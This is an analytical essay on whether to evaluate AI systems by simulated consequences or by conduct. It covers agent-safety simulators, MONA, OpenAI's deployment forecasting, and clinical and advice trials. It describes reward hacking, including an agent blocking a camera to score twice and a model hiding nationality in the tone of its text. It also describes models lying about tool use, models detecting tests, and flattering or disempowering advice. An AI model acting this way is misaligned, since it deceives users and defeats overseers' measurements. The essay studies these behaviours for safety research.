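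Simulation may overstate agents' safety more often than it understates it through false alarms. The safest agent in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time. OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools in sealed-off containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks that offered an opening for it, even when the requests were harmless. Li and colleagues conclude that cruder simulations make agents look safer than they are. However, ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety used different tasks and agents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

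Later simulators gave developers more control over the hazards an agent faces. *SafeAgent* (2025) uses one language model to return ordinary tool results and another to return risky ones. The risky simulator receives a description of the hazard, so when an agent opens a file called manuscript.txt, the simulator may fill it with confidential data. This is a good way to find out how an agent behaves in dangerous situations, but it can't measure how often they arise, and a developer needs to know both to estimate harm.

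*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates whole environments where the agent's commands actually run, covering sixteen kinds of risk. Its developers acknowledge that these environments lack the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real workplaces. They propose moving selected scenarios into test copies of real applications, and later into limited real work where a person approves any action that could have serious consequences.

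Other systems simulate consequences while the agent is working, to stop a harmful action before it runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get one project running. The project works, but other parts of the system depended on the old version, and fixing them may require reinstalling the whole system. In SafePred, a language model predicts each proposed action's immediate and likely long-term effects and checks them against a list of safety rules. If the risk is too high, the agent has to propose something else. SafePred does not simulate the future step by step, because Chen and colleagues consider such forecasts unreliable. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks.

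A high score doesn't show that the forecasts produced the safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the general approach on office-style digital tasks and simulated household chores. When a forecast of danger could block an action, all four agents followed the safety rules better in the digital tasks, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. In the household tasks, three of the four completed fewer chores with confirmed safety than they did without forecasts. Blocking also used about six times as much computation in the digital tasks.

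In their most telling experiment, they deliberately corrupted the forecasts. Some of the safety gains remained, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider. The forecasts also became less reliable further into the future, and good overall accuracy often hid poor detection of danger. As a hypothetical example, if 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a forecaster that always answers "safe" is 95% accurate but detects none of the dangerous actions.

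### Driving, where physics does much of the work

Engineers have had more success simulating consequences in driving. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour on a dry road needs roughly 14 metres to stop once it starts braking. If it brakes half a second later, it travels another 7 metres first. An engineer can calculate, without a real-world test, that this delay would make the car hit a pedestrian 20 metres away.

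The self-driving car company Waymo used this kind of simulation when safety drivers took over from its software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulating the next few seconds as if the driver had not stepped in, to see whether the car would have crashed. Waymo warned that better models might later give different answers, even for such short periods. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company tested its simulator's assumptions on closed courses and thought neither simulation nor real driving alone could show that a car was ready.

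Researchers have since begun to rebuild real accidents in simulation. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) turned US crash reports into 52 simulated accidents on the actual road layouts. *CrashAgent* (2025) also reconstructs crashes from reports, then changes one vehicle's behavior and reruns the scene without the collision. Such a rerun comes close to applying the "but-for" test of causation.

However, driving also depends on human behavior, and no equation can predict what a nervous cyclist will do next. That is a good reason to simulate seconds rather than minutes. The crash reports are also incomplete, so TRACE uses a language model to infer where each vehicle started and how it was moving. If the inference is wrong, the simulator will calculate the consequences of a slightly different accident.

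### When to trust a simulated consequence

A simulator starts from a state of the world, applies an action and works out the next state:

next state = T(current state, action)

where *T* stands for the rules by which the world changes, also known as its dynamics. If the rules and the starting state are both right, the result is right, apart from chance. If either is wrong, the result may be wrong, and nothing inside the simulation will reveal it. So there are three conditions for trusting a simulated consequence: known dynamics, a complete starting state, and checks against real cases.

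A language model can fail the first condition even when it is given the rules. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models from early 2026 the program code of a software tool, the full contents of its database and a command, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and the new contents. The models got the contents right at least 99% of the time when the command changed nothing, but succeeded in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. Letting them reason first raised the best result to about 25%.

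The scoring was strict. A single wrong field counted as a failure, and some fields recorded the exact time of the command, which nobody can predict from the code. But such fields appeared in only about a quarter of the failures on more complex commands, and other mistakes are harder to excuse. For example, three models rejected valid wildlife sightings because they treated ordinary latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid.

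For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong predictions on complex commands came with a correct reply. A transcript would show the correct reply but not the error in the simulated database. Newer models may do better, but a developer who has the code can usually avoid the problem by running the code on a copy of the data. Small errors matter more in long simulations. A simulator that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 36% chance of getting twenty steps right in a row.

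*MCP-Persona* (2026) shows how developers can meet the other two conditions when simulating software. Its developers wrote simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark and compared them with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. Before each comparison, they reconstructed the real system's exact state and loaded it into the simulator. Without this step, a mismatched reply might have come from different starting data rather than a fault in the simulator. Nobody can reconstruct a patient's exact state this way. The man in the bromide case, for example, at first told even his doctors that he took no supplements.

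The checks against real cases also have to be repeated as training changes the chatbot. A simulator that is accurate for the chatbot's current advice may be wrong about the advice it later learns to give, since training favors whatever the simulator overrates. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a sensible remedy, in a system that proposes AI experiments and uses a language model to predict their results. The system runs a few of the proposals with the highest predictions and adds the real results to the records the language model predicts from, so it checks the predictions where overrating would do the most damage. Agent safety lacks even basic checks. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that anyone had validated against real incidents.

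The conditions separate the cases quite sharply:

| Simulated consequence | Dynamics | Starting state | Real cases for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a television has a promised feature | Trivial | Complete, in the product table | Easy to obtain |
| What a database contains after a command | Known, if the developer has the code | Complete, if the developer copies the data | Logs of real commands |
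| A car's path in the seconds after a driver takes over | Well known for the car, less so for other people | Mostly in the car's logs | Closed-course tests |
| A man's health after months of eating bromide | Broadly understood | Dose and health uncertain | Published cases of poisoning |
| Survival on encainide, as seen in 1986 | Wrong in a way nobody knew | Partly known | None until the trial |

Simulation is most attractive for the disasters that have the fewest real cases to compare it with, and some of them have never happened. A developer can still check parts of the simulation, for example whether a simulated power grid responds to the loss of one line as the real grid did last winter. But the developer has to assume that the parts would behave the same way when many of them fail at once.

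## The case for judging conduct instead of consequences

Some researchers think developers should evaluate and train a system on whether it acted well given what it knew at the time, rather than on consequences, real or simulated. Most of the evidence for this is in the transcript. A reviewer of the bromide conversation could mark ChatGPT down for suggesting a chemical without asking what it was for, which would have been just as careless if the user had been cleaning a hot tub.

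Courts judge professionals in much the same way. A surgeon is not negligent just because a patient died. The family has to show that the surgeon fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent surgeon would have done in the same situation. The post *process orientation* recommends that managers judge employees similarly, by whether each decision was right when they made it, regardless of how it turned out. Outcomes still matter in law, since a careless surgeon whose patient recovers usually owes nothing. A developer has good reason to be stricter than a court, because a chatbot may give the same careless answer to someone else.

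### Luck and hindsight

Outcomes depend partly on luck, and people who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it unfairly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students knew the odds, and the two versions of the case differed only in the outcome. On average, they rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

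Many of the students remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it is. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Either the patient or the physician made the decision, and the gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 standard deviations for one decision-maker and 1.1 for the other. Even participants who said outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64. So a developer who wants fair reviews of transcripts should hide the outcome from reviewers, since asking them to ignore it is unlikely to be enough.

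Replacing the reviewers with a language model may not remove outcome bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research in which models comparing clinical timelines changed their judgments depending on the outcome. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related bias called "fallacy oversight", in which a model judge overlooks faulty reasoning because the final answer is right.

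Outcome bias is also a problem for hindsight simulation. Luck played no part in the television shop, but in medicine, an evaluator who sees one simulated patient die may reject sound advice. Showing the results of a thousand simulated operations would be fairer than showing one.

The same remedy works for real outcomes, which considerably weakens the argument from luck. Baron and Hershey accept that a decision maker can learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. A chatbot makes such decisions all day. Suppose a model recommends the bypass to patients whose risk of dying is really 16%, not 8%. Any one patient will probably survive, and the mistake will go unnoticed. But among 1,000 such patients, about 160 will die instead of the expected 80, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

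### Tampering with the measurement

A more serious objection is that a system trained to improve a measured outcome may learn to change the measurement instead. A health assistant rewarded for lowering the user's resting heart rate, one of the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose, might learn to suggest taking the reading just after waking up, which would lower the number without improving the user's heart health.

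Process-based supervision avoids this by rewarding the steps of the work instead of its results. If a user asks whether iron supplements would help them, a system trained this way might clarify the question, search for studies, keep the randomised trials whose patients are similar enough to the user, and summarise those. A person can check each step without waiting to see whether the user feels better. Engineers had similar grounds for trusting the James Webb Space Telescope before launch, because they understood the parts and how they would work together. For some questions there is hardly an alternative, since training a system on the thirty-year effects of a policy would mean waiting thirty years.

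But checking the steps is not enough if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, as reinforcement learning normally does. The system can then learn steps that look fine to the checker and also set up a high reward later on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that cuts this connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

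r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[Σ γʲ r(sₜ₊ⱼ, aₜ₊ⱼ)], for j from 1 to the end of the task

The first term is the reward for the action itself and the second is the expected total of later rewards, again discounted by γ. MONA replaces the second term with a forecast:

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps the overseer can recognize as useful.

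In one of the experiments, an agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. If the honest route takes 6 steps and the cheating route takes 16 (made-up numbers), the agent earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 by the honest route and 2 − 0.16 = 1.84 by cheating.

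Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, but ordinary training reinforces it because the double score comes later. Under MONA, the same step carries a 0.01 penalty and gets no approval, because the overseer sees no use in it. The overseer can withhold approval without realising that the step is a way of cheating.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

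| | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Real overseers make mistakes, so Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the short training may explain the low figure more than the imperfect overseer does.

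### Why the overseer should not see the result

In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

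The hidden signal came back when the approval method changed. A fixed copy of the decision maker now read the summary and decided on the loan, and the result served as the approval in place of a forecast. The model being trained learned to influence that decision maker through the tone of its summaries.

Even an accurate simulator of consequences brings back the incentive to cheat, which challenges the case for using one. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a perfect simulator would give the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. They think it will be safer for future superhuman systems to rely on the overseer's foresight.

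However, MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering users, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. Hindsight simulation was designed for cases like that. The bromide answer was also a single step, so MONA would have discouraged it only if the overseer had noticed the danger.

MONA also limits performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move, move 37, against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts took it for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly values each position by how well an expert would do from there, a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can even do better, but it will struggle to learn plans whose point the overseer cannot see. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of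 the time.

Lower measured performance isn't always a real loss. When a model wrote both a program and its tests, ordinary training produced higher scores because the model learned to write easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on tests it had never seen.

These arguments apply much more strongly to training on outcomes than to using them only to check a system. Choosing between models by their users' hospital admissions also selects for whatever lowers that number, but much more weakly than millions of training steps would.

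### Forecasting conduct before release

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the most developed attempt to measure conduct under realistic conditions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes tests on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The method works as follows:

1. The developer samples recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user's message.
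2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. A language model grades each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check the new model's replies to real users.

The researchers tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about the results of a tool. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after its release but before they looked at the real results. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

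| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Previous model's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts over three releases. The correlation between the forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. That is impressive, though the correlation is less informative than it looks. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by telling common ones from rare ones. Even dividing every forecast by five would not have changed the correlation.

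A harder test is whether the simulation predicts better than assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the results did not support the main preregistered hypothesis. It did better on the changes that matter most, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

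The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This happened 21 times as often as forecast. The researchers attribute the error more to differences between the simulated and real environments than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

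Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests in the study. This matters for judging conduct because a model that detects a test might behave well only during the test.

### Simulating the tools

An agent's next action depends on what its tools return, but running an unreleased model on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents.

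The simulator received four aids: a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their replies, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, about what guessing would give.

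The judge could no longer tell simulated from real, but a convincing reply can still be wrong. A simulator might report that a command had deleted 40 old files when the real command would have deleted 4,000. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the tool simulator, so the judge may miss some of the simulator's errors. The record of the original session is also less useful when the new model takes an action the old one never took, which is when a developer most needs a good simulation.

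### A forecast of behaviour

The graders looked only at the last reply in each conversation, both before and after release, and nobody checked what users did next. The comparison therefore validates a forecast of how often the model will write replies that these graders mark as bad, but not a forecast of harm.

Failures that the grader misses are left out of both the forecast and the check after release. Suppose a model gives 50 dangerous answers per 100,000 and the grader catches 20 of them. The simulation forecasts 20 and the check finds 20, so the forecast looks perfect even though 30 dangerous answers went uncounted. None of the 20 categories covers dangerous medical advice, so the bromide answer might also have gone uncounted unless a grader had marked it for concealing uncertainty.

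OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. And graders need to see the model's reasoning to judge several categories of behaviour. For example, they can identify a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model knew it was untrue. If future models reason less openly, graders will have less evidence for judging their conduct.

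### Where the standard comes from

The students in Baron and Hershey's experiment could judge the bypass decision only because they knew the odds. Considering only years of life, a man of 55 can expect 10 more years without the operation. With it, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, since 8% of patients die from the operation and survivors can expect 15 more years. If the operation killed 40% of patients, he could expect only 0.60 × 15 = 9 years, and the same decision would be a bad one. Nobody can tell from a transcript of the consultation whether the true death rate is 8% or 40%, because finding that out requires counting deaths among patients who had the operation.

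The main weakness of judging conduct alone is that a standard of good conduct often summarises what people learned from earlier outcomes, and it can be wrong if they learned the wrong thing or never checked. Giving encainide for irregular beats probably looked like good conduct until the CAST investigators compared deaths.

Experts' standards may not match their own beliefs about outcomes. RAND's *Appropriateness of Care* describes a study of eight physicians who had rated when surgeons should perform an endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery. Researchers asked them to estimate the chance of outcomes such as a stroke, with and without the operation, in 45 situations. The researchers then used these estimates to calculate when the operation was worthwhile. The results had a significant positive correlation with the ratings for only two of the eight physicians.

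Style can mislead a language model acting as a judge. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), one such judge gave the highest rank to the system whose decisions had the worst simulated outcomes. That system wrote fluently but recommended too many interventions. The result still needs testing with other judges, other tasks and real outcomes.

Some standards need much less evidence about real-world outcomes. An assistant that claims to have run a search when it hasn't is lying, whether or not the user is harmed, and an agent that opens files without permission has broken a rule. Several of OpenAI's categories are like this, and the case for judging conduct is strong for them. It is much weaker for medical or financial advice, where a good answer depends on what will happen to the person who follows it.

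The case for judging conduct is weakest for actions that nobody has taken before. Imagine that hundreds of hospitals let AI agents order their medicines, and that each agent orders a little extra when it predicts a shortage. Every transcript would show a sensible purchase, but together the orders could empty the warehouses. No profession has a standard for this yet. An overseer could refuse to approve anything unfamiliar, but would then block valuable new ideas like AlphaGo's Move 37. Alternatively, the overseer could approve the orders on a guess and then monitor warehouse stocks.

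## Whether better-rated advice leads to better outcomes

Judging an AI's conduct is a useful safety check only if well-rated advice turns out well for the people who follow it. Researchers have begun to test whether it does in medicine and personal advice.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the officer can open or ignore, and red is a warning the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

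Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every officer who answered a survey about the tool said it improved their care. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, which is a reason for caution about letting one language model grade work that another has helped with. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

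The patients' reports differed much less. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevents one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7.2 per 100. If that is 13% of all treatment errors, officers without the tool made one in around 55 visits out of 100. Yet fewer than 5 in 100 of their patients said they weren't feeling better, so most of the errors didn't stop the patient from feeling better by the time of the call. Some errors were probably trivial, some may do harm later, and many patients would have recovered whatever the officer did.

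### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the tool. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group the patients were in phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six family physicians, who didn't know either, then decided which cases were treatment failures, so even this outcome rested partly on expert judgment. A failure could be a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

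The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and AI Consult did well. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 60% of diagnoses were appropriate without the tool, for example, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that to about 72%.)

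The patients' results were far less clear:

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). News coverage could leave readers with either impression. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

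The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups worked in different places. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers, not patients, and the groups ended up very unevenly spread. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where the AI Consult group saw most of its patients, the tool will look bad in the raw totals even if it helps everywhere. Some made-up numbers for two clinics show how:

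| | Clinic X | Clinic Y | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with AI | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |
| Failures without AI | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Patients do better with the AI at both clinics but worse with it overall, because most of the patients treated with it go to clinic X. The adjustment largely removes this problem by comparing officers at the same clinic. In the real trial, the estimate favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics.

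### A failed proxy or a small trial

One reading of the trial is that the ratings were a poor proxy for patient outcomes, since they improved a great deal and patients didn't measurably benefit. The physicians rated written notes, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into those notes, so the record may have improved more than the care. The researchers also checked what officers prescribed to feverish patients, and found that 42% of those in the AI Consult group received proper antibiotic treatment (including none when none was needed), compared with 46% in the other group. That comparison involved only 315 patients and the difference could be due to chance, but it shows no sign of the improvement that the physicians saw in the treatment plans.

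Officers also ignored much of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's decision to follow it or not was justified only 28.4% of the time. An evaluation based only on the tool's messages would have rated it highly without measuring how many of them had little effect.

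Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, gives another reason in the University of Birmingham announcement. Much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

The other reading is that the trial was too small. Its planners chose a size that could detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was a lot to ask of a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13%. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

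n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, which would be a respectable benefit,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.000016 ≈ 17,300

The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients. Clustering adds more. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient provides less information than a patient of a new officer would. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying by 1.5:

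| Failure rate falls from 2.0% to | Patients per group | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (the planners' assumption) | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 1.6% | 17,300 | 26,000 |
| 1.74% (the same 13% fall as in treatment errors) | 42,600 | 64,000 |

The trial had about 4,700 patients per group. If AI Consult really cut failures from 2.0% to 1.6%, the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. A trial that counted only deaths and hospital admissions would need even more people. Agweyu and colleagues put the number at over 100,000, and Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

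The second reading fits the numbers better. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the result is compatible with a large benefit as well as none. It doesn't show that the physicians' ratings are misleading, but it doesn't give grounds to rely on them. The trial has too few failures to test Prentice's criterion, which requires equally rated visits to turn out equally well in both groups. At a failure rate near 2%, the 2,000 rated visits contain only about 40 failures.

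The upper end of the interval is the useful part for judging safety. In CAST, the heart drugs more than doubled the death rate. A doubling of treatment failures in the Kenya trial would fall far outside this interval, so the trial is good evidence against a common, serious harm that appears within two weeks. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, as the researchers warn. They also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other group, which matters a little because each group had only about 100 failures.

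Two weeks is also too short to capture some of the benefits. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. His fast heartbeat triggered a yellow alert, which prompted the officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says that without the alert she would have missed the defect and sent him home. His cold would probably have cleared up, and a caller two weeks later would have recorded a success.

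### Approval before and after people act

Ratings of personal advice usually come from the user, through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how these ratings relate to what they call disempowerment. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead the user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment or act against their own values. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations, and in others it wrote the full text of romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them.

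A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Milder cases were much more common, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of problem.

The classifier also looked for signs that the harm had happened. It found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. These are likely to be underestimates, because a user who regrets a message is counted only if they return to the same conversation and mention it. In one group of about 50 conversations, people who had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own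 intuition".

Sharma and colleagues measured approval in 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. Approval was above this average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm. It was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted moral judgments that weren't their own.

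The ratings don't establish that people recognise bad advice once they act on it. The classifier identified harmful actions partly by the user's regret, and people who express regret will naturally give worse ratings. Someone who sent the same message and was happy with the result would not have counted as harmed. Anthropic also points out in its summary of the research that people who choose to rate a conversation are an unusual group.

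The result for false beliefs is harder to explain away, and more worrying. A bad outcome can correct a user's rating only if the user recognises it as bad and connects it with the advice. The man in the bromide case blamed his neighbour, so he might well have rated ChatGPT's advice positively if asked in his third month.

Approval matters for training because companies often use a preference model, which learns from people's choices to score possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't much change the share that were disempowering.

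One of their examples also shows how hard it is to say which answer is better. At 1 pm, a user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at 5 pm asks Claude to decide what to do next. Both answers say to stop and eat, but one gives firm orders, while the other adds that the user knows their own body best and asks what sounds doable. The grader marked the first as disempowering, and the preference model scored it higher. Nobody followed up to see which answer would leave the user better off. Disempowerment potential is also a proxy, and it could easily be wrong in mild cases like this.

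### Following people for weeks

In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked personal advice from language models higher overall than the top-voted advice on Reddit, including on effectiveness. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure. The effectiveness rankings were predictions, since nobody in the comparison had yet tried the advice.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of GPT-4o's advice with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Of the participants who talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the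 conversation, and the figure was 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The researchers found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

The trial suggests that advice can rank highly for effectiveness without having a lasting effect. It doesn't directly contradict the experts, because the comparison group chatted casually instead of receiving advice from Reddit.

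The 75% is also a first estimate of the share of answers that people act on, an input to the formula for expected harms. The share may be lower for harmful answers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when the justification was bad.

People can also follow advice that doesn't change what they do. Someone who already planned to apologise to a friend can truthfully report following a chatbot's advice to apologise. Finding out what the advice changed requires a comparison group.

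In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how advice affected what people did with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot's advice as more convincing than the human advice by 0.91 standard deviations, and the chatbot as more trustworthy by 0.92, both very large differences. The average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

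This result shows that people can find one adviser far more persuasive than another and still make about the same decision. A developer who used persuasiveness ratings to estimate how often people act on an answer could be badly wrong. The result doesn't show whether the advice was good, because a donation has no correct amount.

The chatbot also behaved differently when Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the money. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, whereas the amounts it suggested in conversation with real people averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

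### Companions that people like

Research on AI companionship provides some of the clearest evidence that a popular system may not benefit its users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly, which controlled its warmth more precisely than written instructions would. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

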